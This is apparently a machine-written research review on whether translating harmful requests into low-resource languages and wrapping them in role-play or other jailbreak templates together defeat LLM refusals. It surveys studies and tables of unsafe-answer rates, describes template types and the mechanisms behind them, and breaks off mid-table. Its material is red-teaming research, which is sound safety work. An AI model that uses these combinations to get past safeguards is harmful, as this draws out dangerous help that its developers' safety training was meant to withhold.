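# Combining low-resource translation with role-play and other jailbreak templates

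## How translation and jailbreak templates each weaken refusals

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse requests for harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Two old and simple methods are translating the request into a language that safety training barely covered and placing it inside a jailbreak template, a reusable text that gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The best-known templates use role-play, assigning the model a character said to have no restrictions. Most researchers have studied translation and templates separately, while a smaller group has tested them together, with mixed results.

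### Safety training and its languages

*A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (Huang, Mo et al., 2024) divides model training into three stages. During pre-training, the model learns to continue text from a huge multilingual corpus. It then learns from examples of instructions with suitable responses during supervised fine-tuning. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Refusals come mostly from the later stages. Developers also hire red teams to try to draw harmful answers out of the model, then train it against whatever worked. Through this training, the model learns a tendency to refuse that is strong on inputs like those in the training data and less predictable on others.

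Most of that data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises its finding as a persistent and growing language gap. Even datasets that advertise many languages can lack material on important topics. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either of the two groups of African languages it examined.

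English safety training carries over to other languages to some extent. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which compared four models across languages, found some evidence of this but concluded that developers still needed to do safety work in each language. Companies now test in languages other than English, but mostly in widely spoken ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on plainly harmful single requests, or 99.53% with the instructions that the company's chat product adds. Both figures combine results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so they are very weak evidence of how the model responds in a low-resource language such as Javanese.

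Researchers sort languages by how much text is available for training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies them by their share of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pre-training text for most models. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. The label doesn't depend on the number of speakers, so Bengali counts as low-resource even though it has some 285 million native speakers.

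Studies also draw the boundaries between resource levels differently. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which found that translation alone could defeat GPT-4's refusals, puts Bengali in the middle group and Arabic in the high one, each a level higher than Deng and colleagues do. Two papers' averages for "low-resource" languages may therefore cover different languages. Resource level is also only a proxy for how much *safety* data a language has, which is the more useful thing to know. The blanks that Onuoha and colleagues found were total in both of their groups, whereas an explanation based on resource level would predict a gradual decline in data.

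Translation can still weaken refusals without a template. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had handled safely in English, translation produced an unsafe answer between 21.9% and 44.4% of the time, depending on the model. But translation does not always make a model more likely to comply. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of commercial models (a configuration being a model with particular sampling settings) in ten languages, and 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Both findings can be true because Migone's measure starts from safe English answers, so it could detect only safety lost in translation, not safety gained.

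### What templates do

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 jailbreak methods on the same 32 harmful requests, most extensively against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Both models are long superseded, but the study is still a good guide to the kinds of template, because these have changed less than the models. The table gives one example of each kind, with the share of requests that got an on-topic answer instead of a refusal.

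| Kind of template | What it does | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the request as it is | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play | Assigns a character said to have no restrictions | 75% | 0% |
| Malicious system instruction | Puts such a character in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from an application's developer | 53% | not tested |
| Rules against refusing | Forbids the usual ways of declining | 25% | 16% |
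| Output-format demand | Requires a form in which refusals rarely come, such as structured data | 34% | 9% |
| Disguised task | Presents the request as an ordinary job, such as an encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |

Real templates often mix these. The role-play template in the table, a popular one from a public sharing site, also contains detailed instructions about how to respond, so Wei and colleagues class it as a combination.

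The zeros for Claude v1.3 cover every role-play template in the study, and the model refused even a harmless control request under them. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. Other kinds of template still worked on it, so the training had not made it robust in general. More recently, Anthropic reported some susceptibility to fictional and role-play framings in Claude Opus 5. It also found that the newer Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the tester presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

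### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, and most later work on combined prompts borrows their vocabulary.

**Competing objectives** is a failure that occurs when a template sets two of a model's training goals, continuing text plausibly and doing what users ask, against a third, avoiding harm. For example, a template may require a cheerful, compliant opening. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text, so the most likely continuation is the harmful answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the compliant opening with a neutral greeting, and the share of requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%. When they took a template with rules against refusing and inverted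 those rules to invite an apology, the share fell from 25% to zero.

**Mismatched generalization** is a failure in which a model can handle inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pre-training draws on far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can read and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The failure depends on the model's ability as much as on missing safety data. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a text encoding that most people can't read and asked for answers in the same encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to make sense of the requests, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it answered 34% of the requests.

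Role-play falls mainly under competing objectives, and translation falls under mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues list translation among the ways of obscuring a request, and Yong and colleagues also explain their GPT-4 result as mismatched generalization. Output-format demands can work either way, since an unusual format may rule out the standard refusal or may be one that safety training never included. These are hypotheses about models whose training the companies keep private, and Wei and colleagues say they could confirm them only indirectly.

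If a template and a translation exploit different weaknesses, combining them could plausibly get a model to answer requests that it would refuse under either one alone. I think this expectation is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because a template works only if the model can read and follow its instructions. A language that the model handles badly might weaken both the refusal and the template. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger, so it has to be measured.

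### The four-cell comparison

Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the same model on the same requests under four conditions: English without a template, English with a template, another language without a template, and another language with a template. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which responses are unsafe, and the unsafe rate is the share of responses judged unsafe in each condition. The aim is to measure the interaction, which is the difference between the unsafe rate for the combination and the rate expected from the two separate effects.

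The encoding experiment happens to have this shape, with the encoded request and the encoded answer as the two ingredients. GPT-4 answered 3% of the harmful requests in plain English, 9% with only the request encoded, 6% with only the answer encoded, and 34% with both. The separate gains are 6 points and 3 points, so one would have predicted about 12% for the pair, and the actual figure is nearly three times that. Now remove a cell. Without the 34% there is nothing to compare with the prediction. Without the 9%, the whole jump from 6% to 34% might be the work of the encoded request alone, and the same problem arises the other way round without the 6%. Without the 3%, nobody can tell how much of the 9% and the 6% is a gain at all. (With 32 requests, 3% is a single request, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

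Few studies of language and safety fill all four cells.

| Study | Neither | Template only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yong and colleagues, on GPT-4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Migone | yes | no | yes | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Deng and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A result from another paper is a poor substitute for a missing cell. The role-play template in the earlier table drew answers from GPT-4 on 75% of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests and on 86% of a larger set of 317. Yong and colleagues tried the same template on GPT-4 with 520 requests from another benchmark and got 56%. A 30-point gap between request sets could easily hide the effect that the borrowed result was meant to show.

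Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail dataset by assembling 315 harmful requests in English and having native speakers translate them into nine other languages, three from each resource level. They test the translated requests in two conditions. In the *unintentional scenario*, the model receives the request with no template, which represents a user who asks in their own language and happens to meet a weaker refusal. The *intentional scenario* adds a role-play template, as a person set on getting a harmful answer might. The experiment doesn't measure intent, and a person can translate a request on purpose without using a template, so it is safer to read the two names as "template absent" and "template present".

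### Which part is in the other language

"A jailbreak in Swahili" is ambiguous, because the request, the template and the answer can each be in Swahili or in English.

In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues kept the template in English and translated only the request. In a separate test, they machine-translated the template as well. The English template is in the model's best language, but the translated one requires it to follow long, odd instructions in a language it may barely handle, so the two setups may produce different unsafe rates.

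The language of the answer gets less attention. According to Anthropic, Claude models typically reply in the user's language, and output quality varies by language. When a prompt combines an English template with a Bengali request, it is unclear which language the model will use. Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both used Google Translate to put the answers into English before judging them. That is probably good enough for telling a refusal from compliance, but it is less reliable for judging whether the answer was useful.

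### Three answers to the question

Do a template and a low-resource language together produce more unsafe answers than either does alone? If so, is the increase larger or smaller than their separate effects would suggest?

One view is that translation and jailbreak templates reinforce each other, because translation takes the request outside the reach of safety training while the template adds pressure to comply. Another is that the template accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the choice of language hardly matters once the template is strong. There is also evidence that translation can weaken a template when the model reads the language too poorly to follow the template's instructions. Different comparisons in Deng and colleagues' experiments lend some support to each of these views. The views conflict only if they are meant to hold for every model, every language and every way of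 dividing the prompt between languages.

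## The case that the two reinforce each other

Wei and colleagues attribute failed refusals to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. If these are separate weaknesses, training that repairs one can leave the other untouched, and a role-play template around a translated request should get more unsafe answers than either method alone because it exploits both.

Translation and templates could reinforce each other in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, some requests might get an unsafe answer only with the template and others only in translation, so a prompt with both would collect the two groups. In the strong sense, the model might refuse a request under either method alone but answer it when the two are combined. Comparing unsafe rates can sometimes distinguish these cases. If the combined rate is higher than the sum of the two separate rates, the two groups are too small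 to account for it, and the combination must have drawn some unsafe answers that neither method got alone.

### Combinations without translation

Wei and colleagues tested the idea with a text encoding instead of a translation. They combined the encoding in one prompt with two techniques that rely on competing objectives (a compliant opening and rules against refusing). Two other versions also constrained the style or form of the answer. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

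| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Text encoding | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| All three | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| All three, with style constraints | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| Fullest combination | 94% | 81% | 3% |

GPT-4 answered 18 of the 32 requests under the three-part combination, compared with 11 under the encoding alone, which was the most effective single part. For Claude v1.3, the number rose from 12 to 21. The fullest version did about as well on a separate set of 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed it. GPT-4 answered 93% of those requests and Claude answered 87%.

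Claude's result is better evidence than GPT-4's for reinforcement in the strong sense. Claude's three separate rates add up to 54%, so at least some of the combination's 66% must be requests that Claude had refused under every part alone. GPT-4's separate rates add up to 81%, so the combination's 56% could consist entirely of requests that at least one part had succeeded on alone. Neither result shows which parts mattered, because Wei and colleagues never tested the prompt with just two of the three. The compliant opening never succeeded on Claude by itself, but it may have contributed anything from nothing to a great deal to the combination.

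The results in the GPT-3.5 column suggest that a combination can fail because the model cannot decode the prompt. Nearly all of that model's responses to the combinations were neither refusals nor answers, and it also failed a harmless control question put in the same form. But it answered 97% of the requests under the role-play template, which needs no decoding. For translation, this means the case for reinforcement is strongest where a model reads the language well but has had little safety training in it.

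Translation may also help because developers can see the popular English prompts and train against them. Yong and colleagues tried three of Wei and colleagues' techniques separately on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The rules against refusing got answers to 12% of their 520 requests, the compliant opening 2.5% and the encoding 0.2%. All three had done much better that spring, though on different requests, and Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards against some of them. Translating the requests into Zulu got answers to 53% on the same version. If a model resists a template because it was trained on English examples, that training might not cover a prompt with a translated request. Translation would then reinforce the template by making it work again.

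*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which scores models on their resistance to jailbreaks, describes jailbreaks as usually combining several techniques. Its taxonomy separates techniques that transform the content of a request, such as encodings, from those that add to the prompt without carrying the request, such as personas. Translation fits in the first group, so putting a translated request inside a role-play template is an ordinary combination of one technique from each group.

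### Where each method acts inside a model

Researchers can inspect an open model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result is a *direction*, and the further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more the model is treating the prompt like the harmful ones.

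Researchers get two different directions depending on where in the prompt they take the activations. One tracks whether the model recognises harm and the other tracks whether it is about to refuse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Plain harmful requests scored high on both. When a well-known persona template succeeded, the harm signal stayed high and the refusal signal fell. An attack that rewrites the request in new words suppressed the harm signal instead, and one that disguises it as computer code suppressed both. The persona result fits the competing objectives explanation well, since the model still registers that the request is harmful but complies anyway.

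Translation seems to act earlier. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.4% and 56.6%. When the researchers removed the refusal direction they had found with English requests, Gemma's compliance in Yoruba rose further, to 87%, so the refusal mechanism had still been blocking some requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute its weakness to poor recognition of harmful requests, because in many languages other than English the models' activations don't separate them cleanly from harmless ones.

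Together, the two papers suggest that translation makes the model worse at recognising harm, and that a persona template then weakens the link between any remaining recognition and refusal. A request that the model still recognises as harmful enough to refuse in Swahili might therefore get through once the template is added. This is an inference from separate experiments, since neither group tested a combined prompt. The closest evidence is the Gemma result, where removing the refusal direction serves as a rough proxy for adding the template.

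The mechanism also has a limit. When Wang and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely, compliance was close to or above 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse well, so changing the language could add little. The template and the language can reinforce each other only when each partly succeeds, the template at suppressing refusal and the language at blurring recognition.

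The evidence about language is also thin. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that only one of Wang and colleagues' 14 languages, Yoruba, was truly low-resource. It also reports that a refusal direction transfers less evenly across languages than Wang and colleagues found, and that transfer depends on how well the model is safety-trained in the language the direction comes from.

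### How Deng and colleagues built MultiJail

The main direct evidence for reinforcement is the MultiJail experiment by Deng and colleagues. In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 harmful requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages and gave them to ChatGPT without a template. The average unsafe rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. Fifteen requests are too few to show much about any one language, and OpenAI had published these as hard cases, so the team built a larger set.

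The researchers added 300 requests from a public collection of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, choosing from those with harmful tags and scores and keeping only the first sentence of each. The resulting 315 requests cover 18 kinds of harm. Besides English, the high-resource languages are Italian, Vietnamese and Chinese. The medium-resource ones are Thai, Korean and Arabic, and the low-resource ones are Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. A second group of native speakers checked a random sample of the human translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. The quality of the translations may not have mattered much, since using machine translations instead only raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate without a template from 10.19% to 11.15%.

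The two models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo (called ChatGPT in the paper) and GPT-4. Deng and colleagues removed most of the randomness by setting both to give their most likely response every time. For the template, they chose the one with the most votes on a public sharing site on September 1, 2023, because a malicious user would probably find it by searching. It is the same role-play template that Wei and colleagues had tested, and Deng and colleagues kept it in English.

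GPT-4 also served as the judge. It received each request with an English translation of the response and labelled the response unsafe, safe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). In the pilot, its labels agreed closely with those of human judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the pilot included no templates, so the kappa doesn't show how well GPT-4 labelled answers given in character, which may be harder to label than plain ones.

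### The four cells

| Language of the request | ChatGPT, no template | ChatGPT, English template | GPT-4, no template | GPT-4, English template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 72.06% | 0.95% | 28.25% |
| High-resource | 4.34% | 81.90% | 3.60% | 40.21% |
| Medium-resource | 11.32% | 81.48% | 4.13% | 37.14% |
| Low-resource | 14.92% | 79.37% | 10.16% | 44.76% |
| Average of all nine | 10.19% | 80.92% | 5.96% | 40.71% |

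On both models, the combination produced more unsafe answers than the template alone or translation alone. With the template, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 89 of the 315 requests in English and to an average of 128 in the other languages. ChatGPT's count rose from 227 to 255, though it had less room to increase. The rates were higher still for someone who tried each of the nine languages in turn.

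GPT-4's result also shows reinforcement in the strong sense. Its separate rates of 28.25% and 5.96% add up to about 34%, but the combined rate was nearly 41%, so some requests must have got an unsafe answer only when the template and translation were combined. ChatGPT's combined rate was slightly below the sum of its separate rates, so it's unclear whether the same happened with that model.

The increase was also consistent across languages. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 had a higher unsafe rate with the template than the same model had in English. The exception was Javanese on ChatGPT, at 71.43% against 72.06% in English, a difference of two requests. Some of the 17 increases were small. GPT-4's rate in Arabic was less than two points above its rate in English, and with 315 requests, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about five points each way. But chance is unlikely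 to explain why nearly every language moved in the same direction, or why the rate for Javanese on GPT-4 reached 52.38%.

Italian is perhaps the most striking case. Without a template, GPT-4 was almost as safe in Italian as in English, with unsafe rates of 2.54% and 0.95%. With the template, the rates rose to 44.44% and 28.25%. A test of translation alone would have shown little risk in Italian, but the template worked much better on Italian requests than on English ones.

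Italian is a high-resource language, though, which weakens the case that the result is about low-resource languages in particular. On ChatGPT, the high-resource group had the highest combined rate and the low-resource group the lowest. On GPT-4, the low-resource group led, but that lead depends on Javanese, since Bengali, at 38.41%, was below both Chinese and Italian. The experiment supports the claim that moving the request out of English strengthens this template, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the effect grows as training text becomes scarcer. Deng and colleagues suggest that the template dominates once it is present.

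The invalid responses suggest how the two techniques might help each other. With translation alone, GPT-4 was often incoherent in Javanese, and the judge marked 13.33% of those responses invalid. With the English template added, that share fell to 2.22%. Across the low-resource group it fell from 6.35% to 0.74%, and ChatGPT's fell by about half. This may be because a long English passage gives the model firm instructions in its best language, leaving only a short request to interpret in a weaker one. Each technique would then make up for a weakness in the other. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and when they translated the template too, ChatGPT's unsafe rate dropped.

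### How far the result reaches

One of the cells can be checked against the results of Yong and colleagues, who tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali without a template, using different requests, machine translation and human judges. They got 13.27%, very close to the 12.7% in MultiJail. The template's own effect is less stable. On English requests, it succeeded 28.25% of the time in MultiJail and 56% of the time in Yong and colleagues' test of the same version of GPT-4. The requests and the judges both differed, so either could explain the gap. The gap is more than twice as large as GPT-4's 12-point gain from adding translation, and that gain might not be the same for requests on which the template already works half the time.

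All of MultiJail's template results also come from a single template. Its popularity makes the test realistic, but also means that OpenAI probably knew about it. GPT-4 had answered 86% of Wei and colleagues' larger set under this template a few months earlier, so the much lower English rates in the June version may partly reflect training against it. If so, translation might add less to a template that the developer hasn't already patched in English. Testing a second template, preferably an obscure one, would have helped to settle this. The template also mixes role-play with other instructions, so the experiment can't show that role-play itself produced the effect.

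The evidence is also narrow because it comes from only two models, both of which OpenAI superseded long ago. Deng and colleagues also tested three open models, but only without the template, so those results show the effect of translation alone and not of the combination.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested translation without a template on seven more recent commercial models, using a selection of MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only one model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, exceeded 10% harmful responses in any language, reaching 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu. In Swahili, most of the models were close to the 7.94% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT without a template. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become much less effective, but they compare their results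 with ChatGPT's 83.49% in Swahili, which was its rate with the role-play template. The comparison therefore doesn't show that translation has lost its effect, and because they didn't test a template, it can't show whether the combination has.

Some newer evidence suggests that templates keep working outside English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested harmful requests in Indian languages with and without persuasive framing, which argues for an answer instead of assigning a character. The framing raised the unsafe rate by an average of 31.6 percentage points on Gemma3-4B and 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B, both small open models. Templates must work in these languages for the two techniques to reinforce each other, but this result does not yet show that they do, because it compares framed and unframed requests within the Indian languages. The framing might add just as much in English.

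For more recent commercial models, the largest combined gains come from Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, who used a template built on rules against refusing. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8% of requests in Bengali without the template, 15% in English with it, and 82% in Bengali with it. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in Swahili, the corresponding figures were 6%, 0% and 47.5%. These are among the most favourable results in a large table. With the same template, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to only 5% of requests in Turkish, a lower rate than in English. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reports that another kind of template, built from a short run of examples, generalizes but does not compound.

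## The case that the template decides and the language matters little

In the MultiJail experiment, the template raised ChatGPT's unsafe rates and nearly removed the differences between language groups. Without it, the unsafe rate climbed as training text became scarcer, and was more than three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With it, the rates for high-, medium- and low-resource languages were all around 80%, within three points of one another. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision, so the language makes little difference.

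This dominance hypothesis covers only the differences among the nine languages other than English. Deng and colleagues also report that translating a request out of English makes the template more effective. They hypothesize that the choice among the other languages, such as Chinese or Swahili, makes little difference.

### Level averages and uneven languages

ChatGPT's results for individual languages fit the hypothesis well. The template raised its unsafe rate from 2.22% to 81.27% in Chinese and from 28.25% to 83.17% in Bengali. With the template, eight of the nine languages fell between 80% and 83.5%. The exception was Javanese, at 71.43%, which is the only reason the low-resource average was the lowest of the three resource groups. Javanese also had the most invalid responses, so part of its shortfall may come from ChatGPT's poor Javanese.

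GPT-4 fits this case much less well. With the template, the gap between its low- and high-resource groups shrank only from 6.6 points to 4.6, and the individual languages moved further apart. Their rates ranged from 2.54% in Italian to 12.7% in Bengali without the template, and from 29.84% in Arabic to 52.38% in Javanese with it. With 315 requests per language, that 23-point spread is far too large to be chance.

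On GPT-4, the template did weaken the link between a language's resource level and its rate. Thai, a medium-resource language, had a higher rate than Bengali or Swahili, and Arabic had a lower rate than any high-resource language. Javanese still had the highest rate, but it is fair to conclude from the GPT-4 results that the amount of training text matters little. Those results don't support the broader claim that the language matters little.

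In the same data, trying a request in all nine languages succeeded more often than using only the most vulnerable one. If the template alone decided the outcome, the same requests would succeed in every language, and trying more languages wouldn't help. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 52.38% of the requests in Javanese, its most vulnerable language, but to 79.05% in at least one of the nine. For ChatGPT, the rate rose from 83.49% in Swahili to 99.37% across all nine. So even where the averages are similar, changing the language changes which requests get through. This may not be special to translation, since rewording a request in English might also change some of the outcomes, which Deng and colleagues didn't test.

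### Seven templates in nine languages

MultiJail used a single template, so its results can't show whether other templates also reduce the differences between languages. Li, Shi and colleagues used seven templates in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024). They took 745 English questions from earlier jailbreak research, machine-translated them into eight other languages, and translated them back into English. A program scored how closely each back-translation matched the original in meaning, and the researchers dropped any question that scored below 0.85 in even one language. That left 365 questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic and Swahili.

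All seven templates combine role-play with other elements, such as a story to continue. As in MultiJail, the template stayed in English and only the question changed language. The models were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA models. Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand as safe, unsafe or non-compliant. Non-compliant responses were off-topic or otherwise not what the prompt called for.

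Without a template, the language could matter a great deal. The smaller Vicuna v1.5 gave unsafe answers to 51.2% of the questions in English and 92.1% in Swahili. GPT-4 was about equally safe in most of the languages but less safe in Swahili. With the templates, lower-resource languages still tended to have higher unsafe rates, but Li and colleagues describe the differences as "not markedly pronounced". Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ChatGPT.

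The choice of template mattered much more than the choice of language. The table shows how each template changed the number of safe responses compared with asking the same questions without a template.

| What the template combines with role-play | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna v1.5 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text continuation, first version | −95.7% | −27.5% | −96.7% |
| Assumed responsibility and a simulated jailbreak | −99.8% | −5.2% | −99.9% |
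| Text continuation and a research experiment | −84.2% | not given | −6.8% |
| A claim to be a superior model | +1.6% | −2.3% | −98.9% |
| A translation task | +25.2% | not given | −96.6% |
| A claimed administrator mode | −66.7% | −15.1% | −96.0% |
| Text continuation, second version | −97.7% | −4.5% | +15.9% |

Two of the templates made GPT-3.5 safer, one of them only very slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had strengthened the model against these two. With either template, though, the larger Vicuna v1.5 gave almost no safe responses, so a template that decides the outcome on one model may have no effect on another.

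The templates raised the unsafe rate of every model except GPT-4. The question set probably partly explains the exception. Many of the questions break OpenAI's usage policies without being especially dangerous, and GPT-4 already answered these freely, so the templates could add little. Without a template, it gave answers that counted as unsafe to 99.2% of the questions about political campaigning and 76.3% of those seeking unqualified legal, financial or medical advice, but only 2.7% of those about fraud.

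The table makes the GPT-4 result odder, because safe responses also fell under all five templates for which it gives a figure. Either safe and unsafe responses both became rarer and more responses were non-compliant, or GPT-4 refused heavily under the two templates with no figure. In both cases, the exception is weak evidence that templates fail on GPT-4 when the request is dangerous. The MultiJail template had raised the unsafe rate of an earlier version in English from under 1% to 28%.

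The study provides very little evidence about low-resource languages. Li and colleagues call Chinese low-resource, but it is high-resource by the CommonCrawl shares they cite, and Swahili is the only low-resource language of the nine. They deliberately limited the number of low-resource languages because they doubted that machine translation would be reliable enough. Their filter may have further narrowed the differences between languages, since it removed every question whose meaning changed when it was translated into Swahili and back.

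### Agents that use tools

More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that can use tools such as a search engine or a file system. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks in English and six other languages. Two of these, Urdu and Telugu, are low-resource by Deng and colleagues' thresholds.

The study used an automated adversary instead of a fixed template. The adversary posed as a user with an innocent reason for asking, spread the task over several messages, and adapted to the agent's replies. This isn't role-play in the sense of the MultiJail template, because the invented character is the user's and not the model's. The comparison is still useful because the adversary applies strong pressure to comply while the language varies.

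The researchers used 176 prompts, made up of four wordings of each of 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of agent misuse. The adversary could try up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns each. A prompt counted as a success if the agent completed every step of at least one plan. The researchers also reported the benchmark's own score, which gives partial credit for things like calling the right tools in the right order. In English, replacing a single prompt with the multi-turn adversary raised that score from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, from 24.3 to 34.1 for GPT-5.1, and from 45.9 to 50.9 for Gemini 3 Flash.

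The next table gives the success rate of the multi-turn adversary in each language.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Chinese | 85.2% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| French | 89.2% | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Ukrainian | 84.7% | 50.6% | 65.9% |
| Hindi | 83.0% | 52.8% | 65.3% |
| Urdu | 88.6% | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| Telugu | 80.1% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
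| At least one of the seven | 98.9% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

Talokar and colleagues conclude that languages other than English do not consistently increase misuse. Their main statistical test uses a *hazard ratio*, which compares each new plan's chance of success in a given language with its chance in English on the same task. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 13 of the 18 comparisons were compatible with 1. In the other five, Gemini was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, and Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu.

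On harmless versions of the tasks, all three models scored about as well in Urdu and Telugu as in the other languages, so poor tool use is probably not hiding a greater willingness to misuse tools in those two languages. Human annotators also checked samples of the automated judgements in all seven languages and mostly agreed with them, so errors by the judges are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

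The results look more like a small effect than no effect. English had the lowest success rate of the seven languages on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and the largest increase over English was nine points, for Urdu on Gemini. The hazard ratios are also imprecise. For GPT-5.1 in Telugu, the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 1.69, which is compatible with a substantial increase. The study does count against the idea that scarcer training text means more misuse, since Urdu had the highest success rate on only one model and Telugu on none.

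The result from Talokar and colleagues gives less support to the idea that the template decides, because they draw their conclusion from single prompts as well as from the multi-turn adversary. If the language made little difference in single prompts, the adversary's pressure had no large effect of language to override. The last row of the table also repeats the MultiJail pattern, with many more tasks succeeding in at least one language than in any single language, though here the adversary also got seven times as many attempts.

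The agent result is more general than MultiJail's because Talokar and colleagues' adversary wrote its messages in the language being tested, whereas most of each MultiJail prompt was in English. The adversary's plans were in English, but writing them in French, Hindi or Telugu instead changed the AgentHarm score by no more than 2.2 points.

### Whether the flat line is a ceiling

A template that gets nearly every request answered leaves little room for the language to raise the success rate, so rates will be similar across languages whether or not the language matters. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) is an extreme case. It tested 50 harmful requests in several varieties of Chinese. Translation alone succeeded 0% to 8% of the time, while an automated search over attack strategies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every variety. The paper acknowledges that rates so close to the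 maximum can't show that the varieties are equivalent.

The same problem affects parts of Li and colleagues' study. Three of their templates removed more than 95% of GPT-3.5's safe responses, leaving too few to show much difference between languages. The older Vicuna models often had unsafe rates near 100% without any template.

ChatGPT's results in MultiJail are harder to dismiss, because its unsafe rate was 81% and a change of language could still have raised it. All but two of the 315 requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. But if a low-resource language helped only with requests that the template had failed on in English, the low-resource group would lead the high-resource group by only about three points, and one unusual language, such as Javanese, could easily hide that gap. ChatGPT's similar rates across the language groups are therefore compatible with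 the template dominating, but also with a language effect that had little room to appear.

A better test needs a template that succeeds only some of the time. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They mainly study the effect of removing certain parameters from a model, but they also ran the unmodified models through both MultiJail scenarios. They used the same English template and the same nine languages, with a different set of requests, translated by machine. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and relevant it was. The table gives average scores, so 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the answers were unsafe.

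| Model and condition | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
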